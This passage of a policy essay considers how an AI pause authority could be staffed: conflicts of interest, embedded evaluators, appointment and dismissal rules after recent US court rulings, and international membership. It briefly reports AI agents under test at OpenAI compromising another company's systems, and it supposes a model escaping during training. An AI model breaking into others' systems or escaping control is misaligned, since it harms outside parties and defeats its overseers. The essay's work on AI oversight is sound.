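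The review found a much clearer pattern among members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Those with financial conflicts were more likely to support the drug, with odds ratios between 3.0 and 6.1. A pause authority should ask its witnesses about their ties too, because it would hear from many, including academics funded by laboratories.

The result for members with ties to several companies could mislead an AI regulator. On a drug committee, those ties may cancel out, because a decision that helps one company can hurt its rivals. But suppose a member of a pause authority owned $100,000 of shares in each of five laboratories. If a halt at one laboratory cut its value by 10 per cent and raised each rival's by 2 per cent, the member would lose only $2,000. If a halt on the whole field cut all five by 10 per cent, the member would lose $50,000. The member would therefore have little financial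 reason to oppose halting any one laboratory, but a strong reason to oppose halting them all.

### When a recusal does more harm than the bias

The odds ratios also help show when a biased member is worse than an empty seat. The table uses the earlier model of a five-member board that needs three votes for a halt. Here the model assumes that one member has a tie to the laboratory, which lowers that member's odds of voting to halt by the ratio found on the drug committees.

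| What happens to the member with the tie | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Votes, with the weaker bias (1.49) | 81% | 5% |
| Votes, with the stronger bias (4.97) | 74% | 3% |
| Withdraws, and nobody takes the seat | 65% | 3% |
| Withdraws, and an equally able substitute votes | 84% | 6% |

Removing even the strongly biased member would make the board miss more dangerous runs, because that member sometimes votes to halt and the seat would be left empty. The difference is smaller if a run needs the approval of two-thirds of those taking part. The board would then stop 94 per cent of dangerous runs with the member and 92 per cent without.

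Members with serious conflicts should still not vote. If they took part, they could also sway their colleagues during the discussion, an effect not included in the model, and the public would have good reason to distrust the result. But recusal protects the decision properly only if someone competent replaces the recused member.

Conflict-of-interest rules can deprive a committee of the expertise it most needs. When an FDA committee met to consider whether muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, damaged the heart and blood vessels, no cardiologist took part. According to Public Citizen, this was partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest. A pause authority would have the same problem if it had to judge a biological danger while its only biologist was recused.

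### Money that arrives through a charity

Rules written for shares and fees can miss ties through charities. FDA committees include patient and consumer representatives, who rarely take money directly from drug companies. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) looked instead at the advocacy groups in which these representatives were active, using 234 FDA meetings between 2013 and 2022.

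At 38 per cent of the meetings, at least one patient or consumer representative was active in a group that received money from drug companies. At 11 per cent, the group's donors included the company whose drug was under review. About half of the patient representatives and three-quarters of the consumer representatives who belonged to such groups were founders, directors or board members.

The FDA's disclosure form may be part of the problem. Ties of this kind belong under "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2 per cent of the form and does not require an itemised list. The instructions do not mention membership of organisations. Kanter and Mankowitz measured how common the problem is but did not test whether the ties affected anyone's vote. If patients' groups or unions are given seats on a pause authority, they should still have to publish their donors.

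The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess evidence about AI but cannot regulate anyone, faced a similar complaint in September 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies the panel had assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts".

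Funding ties do not show that the panel treated either company leniently. Four days before the story appeared, the panel published a brief on an incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI compromised another company's systems. The panel warned that stopping those agents gave no assurance that people could control more capable ones, a warning OpenAI's investors probably did not welcome. Critics could answer that donors influence which subjects experts study before anyone writes a report, and one brief cannot rule that out.

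Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI serve as individuals and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, according to the UN's *FAQ*. They include a senior research director at Google DeepMind and a principal research scientist at Microsoft, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI*. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had recommended a central expert committee with no direct ties to industry or government.

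Interests that members disclose to the UN may not be made public. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (July 2026) complained that the panel's first report contained no declarations of members' interests. The report listed its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but did not state how much each had given or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues did not consider this evidence of capture, but they wanted a standing committee on conflicts of interest, rules for recusal and funding from a common pool.

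The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them. The IPCC's member governments decide on its conflict rules together. The resolution that created the UN's AI panel did not specify how the panel would adopt its own rules, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

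Tucker and colleagues had ties of their own. Their article disclosed that one of them had served on the UN body that proposed the panel, and that its publisher, Tech Policy Press, has received money from the Omidyar Network. The field is so small that people who criticize conflicts of interest are likely to have some themselves, so readers need to be able to see everyone's conflicts.

A pause authority should probably publish its members' declarations, because a biased decision would do much more damage than a biased report. It would also need someone to check the declarations and decide who must withdraw. Otherwise a member could declare a large grant from a laboratory's main investor and still vote on that laboratory's case.

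### A safety committee drawn from the company's board

Disclosure and recusal work best when a conflict affects only some cases, but OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had a conflict that affected every case.

In September 2024, after a 90-day review, OpenAI said the committee would become an independent body that could delay the launch of a model over safety concerns. Zico Kolter led the committee, and its other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. All four also sat on OpenAI's board of directors, and the committee would oversee launches with the full board. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator forms an “independent” safety board* pointed out that this made it unclear how independent the committee was.

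Directors can demand information from a company's executives, while an outsider with better credentials might wait weeks for it. Executives also have reason to listen to directors, who help decide whether they keep their jobs.

A director who delayed a launch would share responsibility for the lost sales and disappointed customers. Recusal could not solve this, because all four members were directors and would have had to withdraw from every decision. Only appointing people who were not directors would have fully removed the conflict. A company can reasonably want its own directors to be able to stop a launch, but they can't replace a pause authority, which would sometimes have to overrule the board they belong to.

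### Who should pay the evaluators

Members of a pause authority could have no ties to the laboratories and still depend on evidence from people the laboratories pay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) describes what Anthropic's promise of employee-level access for outside evaluators would involve. These "embedded evaluators" would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

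Later that month, Anthropic announced that it would work with Accenture, a consulting company, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see and no settled system for funding them. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic would pay Accenture itself but thought pooled or government funding would be better.

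Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this. Still, Accenture would be judging one of its customers. A long halt could also hurt its other work, helping businesses and governments use AI.

In October, six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, began working inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. But Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Some removals are sensible, since a report could reveal how to misuse a model, but readers would have to trust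 that Anthropic had not made METR remove findings that were merely embarrassing.

Some of METR's staff also have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works in a shared research centre that hosts laboratory staff, according to a METR statement quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Gyges argued that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors. That may be true, but a rule against social ties would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models. A more serious objection is that Anthropic could end METR's access at any time.

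Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly criticized the comparison with banks. A bank does not choose whether to pay its supervisor, because the money comes from the state or a compulsory levy. The supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders, and can freeze a product or make the bank raise more capital. They wrote that Amodei's plan had none of these features, so an embedded evaluator would be closer to an auditor. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions, and Arthur Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be false.

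Their alternative has several parts:

- All participating laboratories would pay into a pooled fund, which an independent body would run.
- An evaluator's concern would go to a named senior person at the laboratory, then to its board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step.
- A person whom the laboratory could not dismiss would have the power to stop certain actions, such as starting a very large training run.
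- A cooling-off period would separate the evaluators' team from the laboratory's payroll.

Amodei (2026) wants to go further than voluntary promises, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* listed embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation in November. But the same essay called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The disagreement about evaluators may therefore reflect a disagreement about whether anyone should be able to order a halt.

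A pooled fund would make it harder for one laboratory to punish an evaluation team. If Anthropic provided the team's entire $50 million budget, it could close the team by leaving. If five laboratories paid equal shares, Anthropic's departure would cost the team only $10 million. But the pool has the same weakness as the member with shares in five laboratories. After a halt on the whole field, all five would have a reason to stop paying. A levy set by law or a contract requiring several years' notice would prevent that.

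Evaluators depend on laboratories for more than money. METR's team uses equipment and office space that Anthropic provides, and even an evaluator with a secure salary could do little if the company revoked their access. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite NASA, where separate teams with their own managers and budget check the most safety-critical software. They concede that a contract binds only the laboratories that sign it, and that lasting supervision would need a law.

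Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends, so they might gain if laboratories followed their advice. They disclosed this interest. It is a reason to have somebody else choose the tools, but it does not weaken their argument about funding.

### How strict the rules can be

Strict rules on conflicts of interest can leave a committee with too little expertise. People inside and outside the FDA have warned of this, according to a Searle Civil Justice Institute report on the agency's committees. Congress tightened the FDA's rules in 2007 and later relaxed them. Several studies reviewed by Gentilini and colleagues suggested that conflicts among members became less common after the 2007 law. The shortage of experts could be worse in AI, as suggested by the hypothetical pool that shrank from 1,000 people to 42. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that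 people who can supervise a laboratory have often worked for one or will do so later.

The FDA has dealt with scarce expertise by granting waivers. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, it regularly let members with conflicts take part if their interest was too small to be likely to affect their integrity and the committee's need for them outweighed the conflict. The test is reasonable, but the people applying it may be tempted to overstate their need for experts they already know. The FDA has a separate waiver for ties that only give an appearance of bias. Kanter and Mankowitz reported that it issues these at 27 per cent of meetings and has never published them.

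A pause authority could apply its strictest rules to the conflicts of interest it can remove with the least loss of expertise. Requiring every voting member to sell shares and options would remove a large financial stake without removing any knowledge, as long as the members could find buyers. The authority could also replace a laboratory's computing credits with its own, so that members' research no longer depended on a company whose work they might have to halt.

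Given the results from the drug committees, the rule should be firmer for people who have recently done paid advisory work for a single laboratory. They could answer the board's questions in an open hearing, then leave before the discussion and the vote. The board would still hear what they knew, and the other members could take their connection to the laboratory into account. In a case about the whole field, the same rule should apply to people who have advised any laboratory.

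The authority would also need more than one specialist in each important field. A newspaper investigation cited by Public Citizen found that 33 per cent of the experts at 102 FDA meetings about specific products had a conflict. At that rate, a board with one biologist would have no biologist free to vote in a third of its biological cases. With two biologists, this would happen in about 11 per cent of those cases, and with three, in about 4 per cent. Those figures hold only if the biologists' ties are unrelated, so the authority should avoid choosing biologists who all depend on the same foundation.

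## How members are appointed and whether they can be dismissed

A president who does not want a halt could appoint only experts with no ties to any laboratory and still be fairly sure they would not order one, by choosing those who think the danger is small. If the president can also dismiss members, those who turn out to disagree have a reason to keep quiet.

### Who chooses the members

Letting one person choose every member is quick, and voters know whom to blame for a bad choice, but nobody else can correct a one-sided one. A minister appoints all the members of Britain's fertility regulator.

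Legislators can check the choice of members if they scrutinize the nominees. *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control* (Wiessner, 2026) reported that the Senate approved more than 70 of President Trump's nominees on 7 August in a single 51–47 vote. Voting on so many people at once gives senators little chance to reject one of them. The nominees included two members of the National Labor Relations Board, whose confirmation gave Republicans enough votes to undo decisions that had helped unions. One of the two was the board's only Democrat, starting a second term, so presidents still sometimes appoint people from the other party.

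Several appointers could each fill some of the seats. A president might choose two members, state governors two and a scientific academy three, so that nobody controlled a majority. But nobody would be responsible for the overall mix, and all three might choose computer scientists, leaving the board without a biologist. The U.S. Congress could not itself fill seats on a federal body that gave orders to companies, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that appointees of congressional leaders cannot enforce federal law.

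A list of candidates drawn up by experts can be advisory or binding. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people "to assist" the president in choosing members of one nuclear safety board, but the president can ignore it. Under the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board* section, the Academy must nominate at least two people for each vacancy on a different board, which reviews the government's plans for nuclear waste, and the president must choose from those nominees. If the Academy preferred cautious people, its nominees would probably all be cautious. A binding list therefore moves much of the choice to the Academy's leaders, whom voters cannot remove.

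Members could also choose their own successors. This keeps politicians out of appointments, but a board of sceptics would tend to choose more sceptics, and nobody outside the board could correct the mistake.

Any of these methods can be undone if the rules behind it are weak. For more than 30 years, a citizens' board gave the Energy Department the region's views on Hanford, a badly contaminated nuclear site in Washington state. In August 2026 the department remade the board without consulting anyone else, and the White House will now pick its members, according to The Spokesman-Review's *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* (2026). If Congress wanted citizens or outside experts on a pause authority, it would need to write the method of choosing them into law.

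### A safety board with one member left

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which oversees safety at US nuclear weapons sites, has some of the most careful appointment rules in the federal government. Under its founding law, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* title, the president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. Besides meeting the expertise rule and party limit described earlier, members must be US citizens and may not work for the Energy Department, which runs the sites, or have a significant financial relationship with it or its contractors. The National Academy keeps its optional list for this board.

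Members serve five-year terms. The law gave the first five members terms of one, two, three, four and five years, so that one seat would open each year. If presidents filled every seat on time and dismissed nobody, a new president could not appoint a majority until the third year in office.

Presidents have not filled the seats on time. The board's inspector general reported that the board had not had all five members since before the COVID-19 pandemic (DNFSB OIG, 2025). President Biden nominated Patricia Lee in July 2023, and the Senate confirmed her a year later (DNFSB, *Press Releases*). In the meantime, the board lost its quorum, the three members it needs to make decisions. Lee's arrival restored the quorum for only a few months, until the former chair, Joyce Connery, retired in early 2025.

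Thomas Summers, the acting chair, reached the end of his second term that October. Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reported that his departure left Lee as the only member. She was still the only member in August 2026, according to *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), an article on nuclear-news, a website critical of the nuclear industry. The article blamed the administrations of both parties for this.

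The rules made the shortage worse. Members could once stay until a successor took office, but GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, explained that a 2019 law ended this in most cases. Members can now stay only if their leaving would make the board lose its quorum. Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 36 No. 38* pointed out that this exception could not help Summers, because the board had already lost its quorum.

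Congress had also planned for the loss of a quorum, but not for a board with only one member. Without a quorum, the chair may carry on for up to a year in consultation with another member, and needs that member's agreement to make a formal recommendation. After October 2025 there was no other member. The law also requires the president to nominate someone within 180 days of a term ending or send the Senate Armed Services Committee an explanation, followed by another every 90 days. That might embarrass a president into making a nomination, but a president who doesn't want a strong board can comply by sending explanations.

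Without a quorum, the board cannot even make formal recommendations. In the summer of 2026, its chair told Congress that the board had been refused unredacted reports, operational databases and schedules of highly hazardous activities (Neugeboren, 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*). Five members would have been harder to ignore than one, though a full board might have met the same refusal.

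A pause authority could avoid part of this by letting members stay until their successors arrive. This extra time should be limited, perhaps to a year, because a member whose term has ended can lose the seat as soon as the president nominates somebody else, and a president might prefer to keep the member in that position.

### The commissioner who was fired

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also has five seats, but it can refuse to license a civilian reactor, so its powers are much closer to those of a pause authority. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in an email that gave no reason. Hanson was the first commissioner dismissed this way since the NRC began in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

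Hanson, the Democrat whom Trump fired from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), said that the president had acted without cause and contrary to law. A White House spokeswoman told NPR that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction" (*President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). Trump had recently signed an order criticising the NRC for approving too few reactors. Supporters of nuclear power could fairly say that a president elected to build more reactors needs regulators who share that aim. But a regulator who expects to be fired for moving too slowly is less likely to ask for another safety test.

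The White House soon filled the NRC's vacant seats, and the commission had all five members again by January 2026, when Trump made Ho Nieh its chairman, according to Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026). The law firm also reported an unprecedented number of senior staff vacancies during 2025.

The difference between the two nuclear bodies may come from what happens when they have too few members to act. A company needs the NRC's permission to build a reactor, so a shortage of members there would hurt the industry the president wanted to help. The Energy Department can keep working without the DNFSB's advice. Two bodies are not much evidence, and the DNFSB was short of members under Biden as well. Still, a president who wants AI companies to move fast would have more reason to fill a pause authority's seats if laboratories needed its approval to train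 a model, though this would not ensure that the new members were cautious.

### The two rulings of 29 June 2026

For 90 years, Congress could protect the members of many regulatory commissions from being dismissed without cause. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) ended that power for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, and probably for most other commissions.

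In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed a president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump accused them of none of these, and told them their service did not fit the administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned from the part of the Constitution that gives "the executive Power" to a single president. One person cannot carry out every law, so the president needs subordinates, and must be able to remove them to answer for what they do. Roberts argued that voters then know whom to credit or blame for how officials use power. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners on the theory that they exercised no executive power.

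According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued for the three dissenters that the Constitution does not mention removal of this kind, that the founders disagreed about it, and that the ruling unsettled more than a century of practice. Congress created the first modern independent commission in 1887.

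The majority treated three of the FTC's activities as executive: making binding rules, enforcing them through its own hearings, and suing companies in federal court. It noted that the FTC can order a company to do something, and threaten it with financial penalties, before any court has heard the case. An order to stop a training run within three days would work the same way. It would be very hard to argue that the president could not dismiss members of a federal pause authority with that power.

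On the same day, the Supreme Court left one exception in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). The seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump tried to fire one of them, Lisa Cook, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. No president had fired a governor in the bank's 111-year history.

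The justices voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while her case continued. They found that the law entitled her to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, and that a social media post telling her to resign did not meet that standard. They did not decide whether the allegation was true, and Trump may try again to dismiss her with a proper hearing.

The majority also upheld the governors' protection from dismissal, reasoning that the Federal Reserve differs from the FTC because it follows a tradition of keeping politics out of decisions about money. The first Congress created a national bank in 1791 that the president did not control, and a later Congress created another in 1816. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between this and the FTC ruling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and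 For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

Even strong legal protection against dismissal may take effect too late for a pause authority. Trump announced Cook's dismissal on 25 August 2025, and a court blocked it 15 days later, on 9 September. In the hypothetical case, a member whom the president dismissed on the first day could eventually win in court and still miss the vote.

Since January 2025, Trump has dismissed dozens of officials whom for-cause rules were supposed to protect. Within two weeks of the FTC ruling, and months before the midterm elections, he removed the remaining members of the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission (Swasey, 2026, *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission*).

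### What Congress could still require

Congress could write for-cause protection into an AI law anyway and hope that the courts made an exception, but it would risk giving the president the power to halt laboratories. When the Supreme Court finds a removal rule unconstitutional, it usually strikes out that rule and leaves the rest of the law in force. The president could then control a power that legislators had agreed to only because independent experts would hold it.

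They could guard against this with a clause that cancelled the power to halt if a court struck down the members' protection from dismissal. But then nobody could stop a dangerous run, and a laboratory could try to escape oversight by challenging that protection in court. A better clause might pass the power to an official Congress named in advance, with a short time limit on any order.

Congress has other ways to make the president share control. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that Congress can still require Senate approval of members, a quorum, and a supermajority, and that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about how agencies carry out their work.

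The choice of voting rule also matters because a president can remove members as well as appoint them. Suppose three of a board's five members want to stop a training run, two want it to continue, and the president agrees with the two. The president could dismiss members of the majority, and the Senate would need months to confirm replacements.

| Voting rule | Result if the president dismisses nobody | What the president must do to let the run continue |
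|---|---|---|
| Halting takes three votes | The run stops | Dismiss one of the three |
| Proceeding takes two-thirds of those taking part | The run stops | Dismiss two of the three |
| Proceeding takes four votes | The run stops | Replace two of the three, with the Senate's consent |

If the voting threshold depends on how many members take part, the body can still act when some are ill or recused, but a president can change the result in an afternoon by dismissing members. If the threshold is a fixed number of votes, the president has to wait for the Senate to confirm replacements. Congress could allow substitutes for members who are ill or recused, and keep the required number of votes fixed when a seat is vacant.

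As described earlier, requiring a fixed number of votes means that two empty seats stop every run. A president who wanted to punish the whole industry could create the vacancies by dismissing two members, and the Senate could prolong them by refusing to confirm replacements. A time limit would help. If the seats stayed empty for 60 days, for example, the votes of all three remaining members could be enough to let a run proceed.

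None of these rules removes the threat of dismissal. Members who want to keep their jobs may vote as the president wishes without being told to, and no quorum rule would reveal this. Publishing members' estimates, as suggested earlier, would at least make a sudden change of mind visible.

Requiring the president to choose from an expert list has also become legally riskier. In the FTC case, the majority wrote that Congress may not "saddle" a president with people he cannot work with. The remark was about removal, and the Senate's right to reject nominees is secure. But a court might apply the same reasoning to a law that made the president choose between two names for a seat with power over private companies. A list of 20 would give the president a real choice and be easier to defend in court.

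The ruling also left open how far Congress can protect lower-ranking officials, who work under somebody the president can dismiss. If Congress can still protect them, the examiners who test models might be harder to dismiss than the members who vote. If the law also let them publish, the examiners could then tell the public that a model had failed its tests even if the members ignored the result.

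### Designs that might keep members independent

Members of an advisory body are the easiest to protect from dismissal. The Supreme Court distinguished enforcing the law from powers of "an investigative and informative nature", so Congress can probably still protect people who only investigate and report. But they could not stop a training run, and the government can close many advisory bodies. The Trump administration has ended or suspended more than 100 federal advisory committees (Riddle, 2026, *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards*). A president could not abolish a body that Congress had created by law, but could leave it with one member.

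Congress might try to give the advisers' findings automatic force, so that training had to stop whenever they put the danger above a legal limit. The arrangement suggested earlier, in which an official needs published reasons to overrule the experts' finding, works partly like this. A court would probably treat a finding that stops a company's work as an order. A safer law would require an official to respond within a day of the finding, either by ordering a halt or by publishing reasons for refusing. The advisers would then keep their protection from dismissal, and the official would be responsible for the decision.

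A court could issue the order instead. Ordinary federal judges have tenure for life, but the FTC ruling did not decide whether Congress may protect judges on specialised bodies such as the Tax Court. A judge can issue a temporary order within a day or two, which would be fast enough for the invented case, though few judges could interpret the logs. Somebody would still have to ask for the order. The Supreme Court treats the decision to sue a company as an executive one, so a president who opposed a halt could stop the government from asking. A court would therefore protect a laboratory from a spiteful halt much better than it would protect the public from a president who wanted training to continue.

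The Federal Reserve's governors kept their protection from dismissal in court because of the history of national banking, and it is hard to think of anything similar from the founding era for stopping companies from developing a technology. A new body may therefore not get the same protection by copying the features that make the Federal Reserve an attractive model: long terms for its governors, a budget that does not depend on Congress, and public trust in it to make unpopular decisions. Congress also could not simply give the job to the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court declined in a footnote to suggest that Congress could give the bank regulatory powers only distantly related to monetary policy. An AI model that could break into banks' computer systems might be of some concern to a bank regulator, but one that could help to make a virus would be outside its field.

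Both rulings concern the president's place in the federal government, so they do not prevent California from protecting the members of a state authority from dismissal by its governor. The extent of that protection would depend on California's constitution and courts. Legislators could let the governor appoint some members and the legislature or the state's universities appoint others, and allow removal only after a hearing.

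A California authority would have less reach than a federal one. A laboratory could train a model at a data centre in another state and argue that California had no right to stop it. California could still bar the model from its own market, which few companies would want to lose, but that would come too late if the model had escaped during training. Congress could also override the state's law. For now, though, a state is probably the only American government that could create a body with binding power whose members no politician can dismiss at will.

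A president also could not dismiss the members of a body set up by treaty. The members would depend on the governments that founded it, and a large country could threaten to leave or stop paying. Such a body could order a halt at an American laboratory only if Congress or the president agreed to enforce the order.

### Protection by contract

Laboratories could create a private pause authority by signing contracts to obey it. Its members would not be federal officials, so no president could dismiss them. Congress would have to be careful about giving the body legal force later, because it might then count as part of the government.

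Two companies have already tried rules to protect the outsiders who oversee them. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Under its charter, members can serve up to three terms of three years each. Its trustees can remove members for breaking a code of conduct, but not for how they decided a case.

This is close to what a pause authority would need, and it separates misconduct from unwelcome votes more clearly than many laws do. The weak point is funding. Meta pays for the board through a trust, so it cannot stop a salary because of one decision. But a trust runs out unless somebody refills it, and in 2026 the board's future funding was uncertain. Members who know the next payment depends on Meta have a reason to avoid annoying it, even if nobody can dismiss them.

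Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more relevant to AI because its trustees, who own no shares in Anthropic, elect some of the company's directors. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors. Short terms make it easy to drop a trustee who performs badly, but one who upsets the others over a difficult decision could also lose their seat within months.

A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can also change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Investors can defend this as a safeguard against disastrous mistakes by the trustees. But a long halt might unite shareholders against the trustees, so the trust's protection is weakest when the public would most need it. The trustees cannot halt anything themselves and have to rely on directors, who share responsibility for the company's profits, as the members of OpenAI's safety committee did for OpenAI's.

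A contract between several laboratories could be stronger than either arrangement, because no single company could rewrite it. Suppose five laboratories each deposited $1 billion with a bank, and any that ignored a halt lost its deposit to the others. A laboratory would have to give two years' notice to withdraw, which is longer than most halts would last. Members would serve one fixed term, and their pay would come from money already in the fund.

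This would discourage a laboratory from leaving over a small loss, but it would not stop one that expected to gain $20 billion by finishing its model first. The contract would not bind a company that had refused to sign. The laboratories would also need the antitrust protection discussed earlier.

### Removing a member who makes mistakes

Security of tenure protects bad members as well as brave ones. In the earlier model, a five-member board that needs three votes for a halt stops 84 per cent of dangerous runs and 6 per cent of safe ones. If one member never votes to halt, the effect is the same as an empty seat, and the board stops only 65 per cent of dangerous runs. If one member always votes to halt, the board stops 92 per cent of dangerous runs but also 18 per cent of safe ones. At 40 hearings a year, such a member would take part in about 100 more cases if they could not be dismissed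 halfway through a five-year term.

The threat of dismissal can do more damage because it affects every member at once. Suppose fear of losing their jobs lowers each member's chance of voting to halt a dangerous run from 70 per cent to 60. The board would then stop 68 per cent of dangerous runs, which is almost as bad as having one member who never votes to halt. If each member's chance fell to 50 per cent, the board would stop only half. The same calculation applies to needless halts under a president who wants to see companies punished.

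A state or private authority could protect its members and still remove some of them, but it would be hard to decide what counts as a mistake. If the authority halts a training run, nobody finds out whether the finished model would have caused a disaster. When it lets a run continue and nothing happens, the danger may still have been real, and the public may have been lucky. Removing members because of how their votes turned out would mostly punish bad luck, and would teach the others to vote with the majority.

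It is fairer to remove members for things they can control, such as hiding shares in a laboratory, leaking secrets or voting without reading the evidence. The Supreme Court set a similar standard for the Federal Reserve. The cause for removing a governor has to be serious, and courts should consider how closely it relates to the governor's duties and whether it shows that the governor is unfit or the president only wants a "more congenial" replacement.

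The hearing could be short. Cook was entitled to see the evidence and answer it, and written answers can be enough. A pause authority could give an accused member ten days to respond, with a substitute sitting in the meantime. The substitute should be chosen before any dispute begins, because otherwise an accusation would be an easy way to change the result of a pending case.

Someone also has to judge the accusation. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a majority of the other members remove a colleague. That keeps politicians out of the decision, but the members are most likely to be annoyed by a colleague who keeps disagreeing with them, and a board needs such people. A panel of three retired judges, whom the authority had appointed before any complaint arose, would have less reason to remove someone for disagreeing.

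Incompetence is harder to prove than misconduct, but the authority could test for it without looking at anyone's votes. Each year it could give members ten old safety cases, each with a known fault. Suppose a good member finds 70 per cent of such faults and a poor one 30 per cent. Flagging anyone who found fewer than five would catch about 85 per cent of poor members and wrongly flag about 5 per cent of good ones. A member who failed could take a second test with new cases before facing removal, so a good member would be very unlikely to lose the seat by chance.

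## Which countries should have members

A US pause authority could still have no power over a laboratory in Beijing, even if its members were able, impartial and protected from dismissal. People in Lagos or Lima would also share the danger from an American model but have no say in who judged it. These are good reasons to give other countries seats, but each extra country can slow the body down and make its secrets harder to keep.

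### Four ways to share the seats

A national body, whose members all come from one country, is the easiest to set up. It could act within a day, as the Commerce Department did in June, and police and courts would enforce its orders. Its members could usually see secret evidence. But foreign laboratories could carry on working. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumed a gap of about seven months. With a lead that short, a country could halt one faulty model for a few weeks and stay ahead, but it would be much less willing to halt all its laboratories for a year.

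A national body could also reserve some seats for allies, as Nguyen and colleagues suggested for a body that evaluates models. Allies often share intelligence already, so including them might expose few additional secrets. They could also help with enforcement. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories need, and the Netherlands might be more willing to restrict exports after a halt if a Dutch member had voted for it. But China would have little reason to obey a group of American allies.

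In the United States, the president could probably dismiss members from allied countries under the FTC ruling. A British official whom the president could dismiss would hardly represent Britain, so allied members might have to advise while only Americans voted.

A body limited to the countries that host frontier development could stop nearly all of it with very few members. The American and Chinese governments could agree on a joint order one night and enforce it at home the next day. But each would have to show a military rival evidence about its best models, and most of the world would have no vote. Scher and colleagues expected that, without global enforcement, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

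It would be hard to define a host country. An American laboratory might train a model at a data centre in a Persian Gulf state whose government could cut off the power. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but would have no seat if only model development counted.

Near-universal membership would give everyone at risk some representation, and would bind countries where a developer might otherwise evade a halt. But a body that large would be slow, and its nearly 200 member governments would not keep secrets for long.

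A majority of the world's governments could also outvote the ones that would have to carry out a halt. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia introduced the draft, and its critics included the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. Some of the objections were about procedure, so the vote may exaggerate how much countries disagree about AI. But the draft concerned only discussions, and governments would probably fight harder over an order to stop work.

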